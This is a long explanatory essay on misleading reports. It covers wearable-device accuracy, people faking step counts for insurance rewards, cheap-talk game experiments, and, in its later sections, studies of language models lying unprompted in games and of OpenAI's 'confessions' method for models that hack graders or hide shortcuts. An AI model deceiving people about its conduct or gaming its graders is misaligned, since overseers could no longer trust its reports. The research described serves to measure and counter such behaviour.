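Some of these figures come from favourable conditions. Hogue and colleagues also cite a Samsung watch whose heart-rate error was 4% at rest but 34% across physical activities, and an Apple Watch whose step counts were off by 42% in one study. Their review excludes hospital patients. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography* that few researchers have tested sleep trackers in real clinical settings.

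Overall accuracy can also overstate how well a device tracks sleep. If someone sleeps for seven of their eight hours in bed, a device that recorded sleep all night without measuring anything would be right 88% of the time. The share of waking time a device detects is more informative, especially for a patient who complains of lying awake.

Calorie estimates are the clearest case of systematic bias. *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) compared watches with indirect calorimetry, which calculates energy use from the gases a person breathes. In the study, 58 adults wore four popular watches during a cycling workout, according to HealthDay's *Your Smartwatch May Be Overestimating Your Calorie Burn*. All four consistently overstated the calories burned (Nicoletti, 2026, *Your smartwatch is lying to you about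 how many calories you burned*), and the error tended to grow with body fat. *Your smartwatch might be giving your workouts more credit than they deserve* (Oberoi, 2026) puts the largest errors at 100% or more.

Cycling is hard for these devices to measure because the legs do the work while the wrist stays fairly still, so the error may be smaller for running. Averaging would not remove this bias. A doctor also cannot subtract a fixed percentage, because the right correction depends on the patient's body fat. If a patient loses fat over a year, the overstatement may shrink, and the same workout could appear to burn fewer calories even if it burns just as many.

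Hogue and colleagues report that consumer devices generally understated energy use in studies from 2017 to 2019, and that a later study found the Apple Watch Series 7 about 27 kcal too low on average. This older evidence doesn't fit the suspicion that makers inflate readings to flatter their customers. Estimating energy use from wrist movement and pulse involves a lot of guessing, so errors can go in either direction without any motive, though outsiders can't rule one out while the algorithms stay secret.

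### Steps without walking

All these tests assume that the wearer isn't trying to fool the device, but money gives people a reason to try. In 2016, the US insurer UnitedHealthcare paid employees of the companies it covered up to $1,460 a year, or $4 a day, for meeting activity goals (Fortune, 2016). *The NHS will offer 'discounts and shopping vouchers' to use your phone* (Evans, 2026) describes an English scheme planned for 2027 that rewards people for recording 30 minutes of walking a day on a phone or watch. Corporate backers will fund the rewards, according to *NHS to reward people who walk 30 minutes a day* (Ingham, 2026). StepBet, an app whose players bet on reaching their own step goals, lists its total payout to winners as $149 million.

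In CBS News' *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system*, a man whose tracker could lower his insurance payments describes putting it in a sock and running it in an unheated tumble dryer. It recorded 11,000 steps in 90 minutes. That is 122 steps a minute, an ordinary walking pace, so the count would not look odd to the insurer. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Fortune (2016) reports that users have also faked steps with hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and pet dogs, which can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day.

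In China, Ant Financial and Ping An offered rewards such as coffee coupons for steps. A student told Sixth Tone that she and her roommates had shaken their phones to add steps, and that classmates with better tricks had gained 5,000 steps during a nap. Shine cites reports that an online seller sold more than 25,000 step-boosting gadgets in a month, although some buyers probably just wanted to beat their friends in step rankings.

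None of these accounts shows how common cheating is, which insurers are better placed to know. Discovery, the South African insurer behind the Vitality rewards programme, told members that it was changing how they earned points because of "gaming and abuse" involving unverified activity, according to The Citizen's *Vitality Active Rewards*. TechCentral mentions trackers on dogs and workouts that members had typed in. But a Vitality executive told htxt that most members were honest and that no large proportion was gaming the system. This was an impression, not a measured rate, and an insurer has some reason not to call its customers cheats.

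The design of a reward also affects which kinds of cheating benefit participants. According to *Hourly step recommendations to achieve daily goals for working and older adults*, people in Singapore's National Steps Challenge earned 25 points for walking 7,500 steps in a day and 40 points for 10,000, and could exchange points for vouchers. Someone who had reached 9,900 could gain 15 points by shaking the tracker for a minute. A suspicious number of days just above 10,000 would not be enough to show tampering, because honest participants who took a short walk before bed to reach the target would produce the same pattern.

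### Catching the fakes

Discovery responded by moving towards workouts verified by heart rate. Putting the watch in a tumble dryer doesn't produce a heart rate, so this raises the cost of lying in the sense of Kartik's model. Members can still lend the watch to a friend who runs.

Software can also learn to recognise faked movement. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, paid 14 people $2 each time they fooled a phone's activity classifier by making it detect walking while they sat, or sitting while they walked. Four never succeeded. Whenever someone did, the researchers retrained the classifier on that person's fake movements and let them try again. Everyone ran out of ways to fool it before the ten-round limit.

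The researchers then tested whether one person's tricks help to catch another's. They trained a classifier on the ordinary movements of 13 people and tried it on the fakes of the fourteenth. It identified what that person was really doing about 47% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Including the 13 people's fakes in the training raised this to 84%, with little effect on its accuracy for ordinary movement. (The paper's abstract gives a bigger jump, from 38% to 84%, but the lower figure comes from classifiers trained on only one person.)

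A participant earning $2 a time gives up sooner than a customer with hundreds of dollars at stake, so the 84% may be too high an estimate for an insurer. Saeb also conceded, in Drug Store News' *New research guards against activity tracker cheaters*, that the system can't recognise a tracker attached to a dog. In that case the tracker records real movements that aren't its owner's.

Some fitness records are faked without using a sensor. *Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services* (2021) reports that the fitness service Strava accepted a run at more than 14,000 km/h, which a simple plausibility check would have stopped. *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving* (2017) describes falsified records that Fitbit's servers accepted as legitimate, and recommends that manufacturers verify data more rigorously.

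### Days off the wrist

A wearer can mislead a receiver without faking any data. Suppose someone walks 10,000 steps on three days of the week and 4,000 on the other four, for a true average of about 6,600. If they wear the watch only on the active days, it records an average of 10,000, and every reading is correct. A patient can mislead a doctor in the same way by showing only the three worst nights from a month of mostly good ones.

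These are disclosure choices rather than lies, but the unravelling argument applies only partly, because people also take watches off to charge them or because of a rash, or forget to wear them. A receiver who treats every gap as an inactive day would penalise some honest people. Asking for the last 14 nights, whatever they contain, works better than asking for examples, because the patient no longer chooses which nights to show.

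Users can also have an incentive to record fewer steps than they take. According to *Put your money where your feet are*, StepBet calculates each player's goal from earlier step counts. A player who leaves the tracker at home for a few weeks before joining could therefore get an easier goal. StepBet flags suspicious behaviour and may ask players for more data, but a low count before the bet looks the same whether the player was inactive or wasn't wearing the tracker.

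### What regulators ask of trial data

Drug companies increasingly want to use wearables in clinical trials, where a misleading reading could help an ineffective drug reach the market. FDA's *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023) makes nonbinding recommendations and distinguishes verification from validation. *Verification* means confirming that the device measures a physical quantity, such as acceleration, accurately and precisely. *Validation* means confirming that it correctly assesses what the trial needs to know, such as steps taken, in people like the trial's participants. An algorithm that counts healthy people's steps may fail for patients with Parkinson's disease who shuffle, and a bumpy car ride may register as a tremor.

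Other recommendations address the weak points in a reading's route:

- Companies should control access where feasible, and training should confirm that only the participant or a caregiver will use the device.
- They should plan for missing data, for example with reminders, automatic alerts and a trial run before the study starts.
- They should log every software update and make sure that it doesn't alter the measurements. If it does, they should compare data from before and after, and a significant change may invalidate the results.
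- They should consider whether participants can see their own readings, because this may change how they behave or how they judge the treatment.

Participants in a trial usually have less reason to cheat than an insurer's customers, because their pay rarely depends on their step count. Insurers could still copy much of this list. But device makers can keep their formulas secret, because FDA relies mainly on testing a device's output. For many commercial devices, it accepts that the maker's published technical descriptions may be enough. It generally doesn't intend to ask for raw signals, such as voltages, during inspections. A company that keeps them anyway could recalculate its results if an update changed the scoring halfway through.

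### A patient awake, a ring recording sleep

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an insomnia drug trial that uses a wearable instead of sleep diaries. A doctor faces a similar choice between report and device when a patient describes lying awake at three in the morning but the patient's ring recorded sleep. At the Oura error rates above, the ring records sleep 94% of the time when its wearer is asleep and 26% of the time when the wearer is awake. A record of sleep is therefore 3.6 times as likely (0.94/0.26) if the patient was asleep as if the patient was awake.

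Suppose the doctor has heard the patient but not yet looked at the ring's data, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient was awake, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 3.6 to account for the ring's data gives odds of 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%. The doctor should become much less sure but still lean slightly towards the patient's account.

| Chance that the patient was awake, before the ring's data | After a record of sleep | After a record of sleep, if the ring misses half of this patient's wakefulness | After a record of wakefulness |
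|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 53% | 68% | 98% |
| 90% | 71% | 83% | 99% |

The last column, based on average error rates, shows that the ring is much better at confirming a complaint than at refuting one. The third column matters because published error rates are averages, and the ring may miss more of the time awake for someone with insomnia who lies still in the dark, since a movement sensor then has little to detect.

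The ring scores each short stretch of the night, usually 30 seconds, so half an hour contains 60 scores. A long run of sleep scores is only slightly stronger evidence of sleep than a single one, because the errors aren't independent. If the ring scores lying still as sleep at three o'clock, it will probably do the same at ten past. Multiplying the odds by 3.6 for each score would therefore wrongly make it look virtually impossible that the patient was awake.

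Suppose the patient reports sleeping five of eight hours and the ring shows seven. At the average error rates, five hours of sleep would produce a reading of 0.94 × 5 + 0.26 × 3, or about 5.5 hours. To reach seven, the ring would have had to record 77% of the patient's waking time as sleep. That is possible, but the patient may also have slept longer than it felt. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* points out that people often can't accurately recall when they fell asleep or woke in the night. A night of polysomnography could help settle which it was. The ring's data can't refute a complaint of waking up exhausted, though, because a patient can feel that way after seven hours of sleep.

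The doctor should also ask whether the patient looked at the ring's score before describing the night. If so, agreement between the description and the score is much weaker evidence, because the patient may just be repeating the score.

### When a device makes lying harder

A device makes lying hardest when the record goes straight to the receiver and a bigger fake takes more effort. Faking activity is harder than faking inactivity, because an inactive customer has to put the device in a dryer or on a dog or a friend, while a disability claimant can simply leave the watch in a drawer. A watch that also records a pulse narrows this difference because it can show that nobody was wearing it. A high step count from a watch the claimant was wearing is therefore strong evidence against a claim of being unable to walk, but a low count is only weak evidence for one.

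A wearable's number can seem more reliable than it is when nobody has checked the device's accuracy for people like the wearer. If a watch shows 400 kcal for a workout that burned 200, a wearer who eats an extra 400 kcal ends up 200 kcal over, or 1,000 kcal over in a week with five such workouts. Nicoletti notes that the people most likely to count calories to manage their weight may get some of the least accurate figures. The number becomes more misleading when it is passed on, because a doctor or an AI assistant that receives "400 kcal" may not learn which watch produced it, which software version it ran or how much body fat the wearer has.

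## The same game played by people, learning algorithms and language models

Records and sensors can show that a report was wrong, but not how far the reporter's interests differed from the recipient's. In a laboratory version of the Crawford–Sobel game, the experimenter knows both the state and the bias, having drawn the first and set the second through the players' payoffs. Researchers have used this method to study people, learning algorithms and language models as senders.

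| Sender | How the sender chooses a message | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Reads the rules and thinks about how the other player will respond | Another person, who earns money for accurate decisions |
| A learning algorithm | Repeats messages that have paid off before | A second learning algorithm, or an ideal receiver who always knows what the messages currently mean |
| A language model | Reads the rules in a prompt and writes one message | A statistical program that researchers fit to the messages afterwards |

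The receivers differ as much as the senders do, and they account for some of the differences in the results.

### People reveal more than equilibrium allows

Blume, Lai and Lim (2020) review experiments in which people played both roles, knew the rules and were paid according to the outcome, in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. They describe over-communication as a persistent theme when there is one sender and one receiver, meaning that messages convey more than any equilibrium allows. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested the Crawford–Sobel game itself in 2006. According to a summary by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still conveyed more than in the most informative equilibrium.

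The excess is easiest to see in a game where the theory predicts no communication. The survey gives an example with two equally likely states. Each cell shows the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| True state | Receiver acts on state 1 | Receiver acts on state 2 | Receiver plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

State 1 could be an urgent patient, and state 2 a patient whom the doctor would send home. If everyone were honest, the second patient would get −1, but would get 1 by claiming to be urgent. When both make the same claim, the doctor gets 1.5 on average by treating both as urgent or sending both home, and 2 by playing safe. The doctor therefore plays safe whatever anyone says, and this is the only equilibrium outcome. Yet when Andreas Blume and three colleagues ran an experiment with this kind of incentive, senders in state 1 did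 identify themselves. According to the survey, this pattern was remarkably stable.

In theory, a faulty channel could help both sides in this game. Suppose only urgent patients send a message, and half the messages get lost. Silence then no longer proves that a patient isn't urgent, so the doctor can reasonably play safe after hearing nothing, and the other patients have no reason to pretend to be urgent. Blume, Lai and Lim point out that over-communication leaves little room for improvement, because people already communicate well when the channel works.

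### Reluctance to lie, or too few steps of reasoning

Many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it. Adam Smith, whom the survey quotes, wrote that violating the truth naturally tends to cover the guilty person with shame. Kartik's model includes this aversion to lying, and in the pain example a moderate aversion raised the share of uncertainty that reports remove from 63% to 95%.

The other explanation is that people don't think the game through. In *level-k* models, each player starts from the literal meaning of messages and reasons a limited number of steps ahead. In the pain example with a bias of 0.1, a patient whose pain is 0.4 reports 0.4 with no steps of reasoning, 0.5 after one step and 0.6 after two.

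Exact reports unravel in the theory because this sequence never stops. If it stops after a step or two, the reports stay informative. Suppose every patient reasons one step ahead and the doctor knows it. The doctor can then work out everyone's pain except among the 10% with the most, who all report 1, so the reports remove 99.9% of the uncertainty. If instead half the patients are honest and half add 0.1, a report of 0.5 could mean 0.4 or 0.5, and the doctor's best response is 0.45. The reports still remove about 97% of the uncertainty.

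Vincent Crawford pioneered this approach to lying, and according to the survey, Cai and Wang applied it to their data with considerable success. That success doesn't rule out a reluctance to lie. A patient who tells the truth may be honest on principle or may not have thought of exaggerating, and a single report looks the same either way.

Practice could help separate limited reasoning from reluctance to lie. Players who hadn't thought far enough should exaggerate more as they see what others gain by it, while those who dislike lying should change less. The stability in the experiment by Blume and his colleagues slightly favours reluctance, although players may also learn slowly. The answer matters for triage because patients return repeatedly and some, as Brenman and colleagues found, learn which phrases work.

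Receivers make mistakes too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on biased messages and others in which they discounted messages too much. A receiver can therefore make poor use of a message even when it contains a lot of information.

The laboratory results suggest that the equilibrium figure of 63% may be too pessimistic for a doctor whose patients have a bias of 0.1. But laboratory players exaggerate a number the experimenter gave them, usually for small sums, and patients may find it easier to justify exaggerating real pain to get treatment.

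### Building a language by trial and error

When people's interests agree, they can create a language from messages that initially mean nothing. In an experiment that Blume and his colleagues published in 1998, groups of six senders and six receivers played 20 rounds with changing partners. There were two states, two actions and two messages, "A" and "B". Everyone could see which messages senders in each state had used in earlier rounds. Across 15 groups, players reached the right result 48% of the time in the first round, about what guessing would achieve, and 95% of the time in the last.

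In a later, harder experiment with three states and no information about other pairs, participants developed a complete language in only three of ten sessions. A language can also be hard to transfer. Weber and Camerer had pairs of people develop a shorthand for describing photographs, then merged the pairs into larger groups. The task took longer after the merger, and although the groups improved with practice, they never regained their earlier speed.

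*Q-learning* also works by trial and error, but without reasoning about the other player. The sender's program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each entry estimates the reward for sending that message in that state.

Suppose the state is 0.4 and the bias is 0.1, so the sender's ideal action is 0.5. The entry for one message is −0.04. The program sends that message, and the receiver responds with 0.4, which gives a payoff of −(0.4 − 0.5)², or −0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way towards this payoff, from −0.04 to −0.037. The program usually sends the message with the highest entry but occasionally tries another, because otherwise it might never find a better one.

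In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such programs play each other, one as sender and one as receiver. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, with six possible states from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The programs typically settled down in less than a million rounds. They reached an equilibrium at nearly every level of bias and came close at the rest, losing at most about 0.00085 on average by not responding optimally.

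When the states are 0.2 apart, complete honesty is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, half the gap, and babbling is the only equilibrium for biases above 0.3. Between these values, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They switched to the less informative one where the sender was nearly indifferent between the two.

At biases below 0.1, the learning algorithms communicated less than they could have. They reported the state exactly only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had fallen back to the equilibrium that is best for biases just above 0.1. More experimentation during training brought the results closer to the most informative equilibrium. Giving the sender nine messages for the six states made no real difference, much as a third box on the pain form didn't preserve a third level of information.

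Condorelli and Furlan see a resemblance to human play because, they say, people slightly under-communicate. That claim conflicts with the survey and with the title of the main paper they cite, by Cai and Wang, which begins with "Overcommunication".

One of their variations produced an outcome that no equilibrium allows. When low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect the outcome arose because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from.

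### A receiver who always knows the code

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) also uses a Q-learning sender, but its receiver always knows the sender's current *policy*, which is how likely the sender is to use each message in each state. The receiver responds to each message with the average state in which the sender currently uses it. Each receiver is only one of many, so it doesn't try to train the sender. The health equivalent would be a patient who always knew how often an assistant's "I'm confident" was currently right.

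When the sender has no bias, its program learns to communicate well even if its messages start out meaningless. Suppose it happens to use one message slightly more often when the state is high. The receiver learns to respond to that message with a slightly higher action. Because this brings the sender a good reward in high states and a poor one in low states, its program shifts its use of the message further towards high states, which makes the message more informative.

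Calvano and colleagues prove that if the policy settles down and experimentation is rare enough by then, the messages must remove at least a certain share of the receiver's uncertainty. That share is 98% with 21 equally spaced states and gets closer to 100% with more states. In the 21-state case, the worst language that meets their conditions puts states into groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, from lowest to highest. Each group has its own message, so the receiver makes small errors at both ends of the scale and none in the middle.

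In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the messages removed between 98.0% and 99.5% of the uncertainty. Even simulations that started from complete honesty ended below 100%, at 98.5% to 99.7%.

Experimentation causes this shortfall. Suppose that early in training a program sends a random message in 10% of rounds and otherwise reports its state truthfully. The receiver's best response to "0.1" is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, because the message might be random, and its best response to "0.05" is 0.095. A sender whose state and ideal action are both 0.1 therefore does better by sending "0.05". Senders in different states near the ends of the scale start to use the same messages, and the program can get stuck doing this even after it has almost stopped experimenting. Reducing experimentation very slowly nearly always avoids the problem.

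With a bias of more than half the gap between states, or 0.025 on this grid, Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender's policy can't settle on any equilibrium. Since it can't settle anywhere else either, it keeps changing. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more stable messages, while the messages for lower states rotated in a pattern that the researchers compare to an escalator:

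1. In a lower state, the program discovers that a message from a slightly higher state brings a better response, and starts using it.
2. The receiver knows this and responds to that message with a lower action.
3. In the higher state, the program gets less from its old message and moves on to one from further up.
4. The message that the lowest state used to send falls out of use, apart from random experiments. The receiver treats it as no news and responds with about 0.5. The program then adopts it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

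At any moment, most of the lower states still have fairly distinct messages, and the receiver has learned what each one currently means. On average, both sides did better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a company whose interests differ from its users' might benefit both itself and them by leaving its advice to such an algorithm, even if it could calculate the best equilibrium itself.

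Two features probably explain why these policies kept changing while those of Condorelli and Furlan settled. In the model by Calvano and colleagues, experimentation never stops completely, so the receiver's responses never quite match equilibrium responses, and the sender keeps adjusting to the difference. Their receiver also responds immediately, while Condorelli and Furlan's learns at the same pace as the sender.

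Reducing the sender's experimentation more slowly helps when interests agree, but when the sender is biased it eventually makes the cycling policy worse for the sender. A developer who isn't sure whether the assistant's interests match the patients' therefore can't rely on longer training to be safe.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly the receiver learns. The researchers found similar results when the receiver had to learn too, but learned faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might collapse into babbling. If "fairly confident" meant 80% in March and 65% in June, a patient who consulted the assistant twice a year would be unlikely to notice. Familiar words may limit this drift. When the simulations included either a small penalty for departing from the ordinary meanings of messages or some receivers who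 took messages literally, the sender learned to use those meanings.

### Language models report the truth plus their bias

Language models can play the game without first developing a language over millions of rounds. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the state, the bias and both payoff formulas, and asked for one short message. Four were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from several follow-up conditions.

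The information measure is how much a message reduces uncertainty about which of 20 equal bins on the scale contains the state. A value of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B because its answers too often broke the required format.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Ratio |
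|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

Like people's messages, the models' messages carried less information as the bias grew, but still more than in equilibrium. How much more depends on the measure, because this one counts fine distinctions that barely affect squared errors. On the measure used for the pain example, the equilibrium with a bias of 0.12 removes 58% of the uncertainty, while the models' median loss implies that their messages removed about 98%.

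The models typically reported the true state plus their bias. With a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, for example, the message would be "0.52". When the bias was zero, they reported the state exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus 0.01.

A person who reasons one step ahead would play this way, assuming that the receiver believes the number. The number is false if it is meant as the state. Anyone who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth, but a patient who took "0.52" literally would be off by 0.12, which is exactly the error the sender wanted.

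Changing the instructions made little difference to how much the messages revealed. One prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff, one stressed that accurate and honest communication was important, and one was neutral. With a bias of 0.01, the models must have added the bias to nearly all the messages written under the honesty prompt too, since those made up a third of the total.

### What the models did with a hint

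In another test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. They then checked how often a message named one of that equilibrium's intervals, with boundaries correct to within 0.005.

| Model | Messages naming a correct interval, across the four positive biases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% |
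| The four older models | Almost none |

The reasoning models could therefore produce the equilibrium when prompted, although none adopted it unprompted. They may not have derived it, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and very probably appears in their training data.

To test whether the models were calculating the equilibrium, the researchers gave them a false hint with two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 often gave only a label such as "Interval 9", which matched the false hint but didn't define the interval's boundaries. It may have done well with the correct hint by calculating, or by recalling a formula that works for whatever number it is given.

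The hint also revealed a mistake in the researchers' analysis. Their program took the first number in each message and used one straight-line formula to convert it into an estimate of the state. This worked for "0.52", but the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program reported only two groups and an information value of 0.17. After the researchers gave each type of message its own conversion rule, the value rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53.

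A second error made the first harder to spot. The method for counting intervals added a penalty of 5.3 for every extra interval, although the total variation to be explained was only about 17. It could therefore never report more than two intervals, even for a sender that followed a seven-interval equilibrium perfectly. The researchers corrected this and added the direct check of the text, which uses no fitted program.

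These errors were on the receiver's side of the game. The first program could not extract content that was already in the messages, and the corrected program could. A hospital system that converts patients' free text into a severity score could lose information in the same way, and a doctor who saw only the score might blame the patients for being vague.

### Why candour paid

In the theory, a sender loses by being candid because the receiver responds to each message separately. The benchmark's receiver was instead a program that the researchers fitted to each model's messages after collecting them, so it learned to undo any consistent exaggeration.

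With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the model's ideal is for the receiver to choose 0.52. If the model always adds 0.12 to the state, the receiver learns to subtract it, turns the report of 0.52 into 0.40, and leaves the model with a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. In this one case, the model would do better by reporting 0.64, which the receiver would turn into 0.52. But if the model always added 0.24, the receiver would learn to subtract 0.24, and the gain would disappear.

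| Sender's policy with a bias of 0.12 | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Reveal the state, with or without a constant exaggeration | 0.014 |
| Use the two equilibrium intervals | 0.050 |
| Babble | 0.098 |

Honesty was therefore the best policy. The fitted receiver in effect let each model make the binding promise that patients in the pain example would like to make but can't. When the researchers hinted at the equilibrium, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

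The prompts described a single exchange and didn't mention that the receiver would adapt to the model's habits, so these payoffs don't explain why the models were candid, though they do limit what the candour proves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness would earn a higher payoff, and they propose testing that next.

Such a test could show the model how the receiver handled its last message before it writes another. A model shown that the receiver subtracts 0.12 might start adding 0.24, which would be the first step in the unravelling that the theory describes. If it still added 0.12 after many rounds, that would be better evidence of a fixed habit of candour. Unlike the benchmark's receiver, a single patient rarely sees enough answers to learn an assistant's habits. A developer with thousands of logged answers, and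 the correct answers to compare them with, could learn those habits much better.

### Lying without instructions to lie

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested a different kind of cheap talk, in which candour put the model at a disadvantage. It had 18 models play simple games in which each player chooses A or B. The model chose first and then sent the other player a message in its own words. A model that had chosen A might write, "I've decided to choose B." The message is about the model's own conduct, so it is closer to an assistant's claim that it followed instructions than to a message in the Crawford–Sobel game, which is about a state on a scale.

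The main game was *Matching Pennies*, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player whose message is believed wins by lying and loses by telling the truth. Taylor and Bergen changed one feature at a time and ran each version 144 times per model. A language model and a human rater classified the messages, and a second person helped settle disagreements. The human rater didn't know which version each message came from.

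| Situation where lying could pay | Comparison | Models that lied significantly more in the first situation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | A game in which every payoff is zero | 11 of 18 |
| Matching Pennies | A game in which both players can get their best result together | 4 of 18 |
| The other player hasn't chosen yet | The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| No mention of lying | A reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

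The second comparison is the weakest, possibly because the models acted strategically. In the cooperative game, one option is safe and the other pays well only if both players choose it. Models promised the cooperative option and then took the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. After correction for multiple comparisons, only four models still showed sensitivity to payoffs.

The timing result is harder to dismiss as random error. Eleven models lied less when the other player had already chosen and a message couldn't change anything. The prompt didn't mention deception, except in the reminder used in the last comparison. That reminder eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often.

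In Matching Pennies, the models that lied most did so about half the time. Messages that are false half the time reveal nothing, which is the babbling that theory predicts when interests are completely opposed. If a sender always lied, the receiver could assume the opposite of each message. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational sender would also lie half the time, but they consider the match weak evidence that the models reasoned like one.

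Models that scored better on two reasoning tests generally adjusted their lying more to the situation, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59, although only some of the comparisons were statistically significant. The reasoning versions of two models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3 30B, also lied more in Matching Pennies than the ordinary versions. Reasoning versions receive additional training, so the difference may come from something in that training other than reasoning. Many of the 18 models are old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, so their lying rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

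Exchanging messages can also make models' play more stable. In repeated games between small models, Lorè and colleagues found that players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

Taylor and Bergen studied only how models send messages and assumed that the listener would believe them. In a follow-up, they told Llama 3 70B explicitly what the other player knew, and it lied significantly less in Matching Pennies. Some of the original lying may therefore have occurred because the prompt left this unclear. Patients who ask an assistant whether it checked a dose leave it just as unclear, since few mention whether they could find out for themselves.

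## Experiments on AI models' reports about their own conduct and accuracy

Unlike a patient, a developer who asks an assistant whether it checked a dose can reward the reply. The models in the games above had no special training in reporting on themselves. Researchers have tried to train models to report on their conduct ("I followed your instructions") and their accuracy ("I'm 90% sure").

### A second output with its own reward

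In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *confessions*. A confession is a second output, rewarded only for honesty, in which a model states whether its first answer followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user as usual. A reward model, which is a program that grades outputs during training, scores the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
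2. A message from the developer then asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, says whether it followed each, and names anything it was unsure about.
3. A separate reward model judges whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
4. This second score affects only the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

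Without the last step, admitting a fault would lower the model's score. In an invented example, a model earns 1 point by taking a shortcut that the first grader misses. It gets another point if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts half of all false denials and 90% of true admissions.

| | Deny the shortcut | Admit the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points if an admission forfeits the answer's reward | 1.5 | 0.9 |
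| Expected points if the rewards are separate | 1.5 | 1.9 |

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the incentives for a model's main answer and its confession. If a model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, trying to fool the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, honesty earns more on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones, even if false ones fool it 50% of the time.

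Barak and colleagues expect this to be the usual case. A model that cheated can show how it did so, and the judge then only has to check that claim rather than search the whole answer for faults. Such an admission is closer to provable disclosure than to cheap talk. A model's statement that it did nothing wrong comes with no comparable evidence, so a developer has less reason to rely on it.

Admissions can also be false, especially when nobody checks the evidence. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, and it admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs. Some of the admissions about citations may have been true, because language models invent citations even without being trained to.

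In Crawford–Sobel terms, a separate honesty reward is meant to eliminate the bias in the confession while leaving it unchanged in the answer. This works only if the judge scores a truthful confession highest. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which rewards a model for writing more even when it has nothing more to confess.

### A judge that was bad at counting

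OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating on tests or inventing facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it had broken its instructions. That rate would be nine times out of ten if the model had broken them in 44% of cases, but only six times out of ten if it had broken them in 11%.

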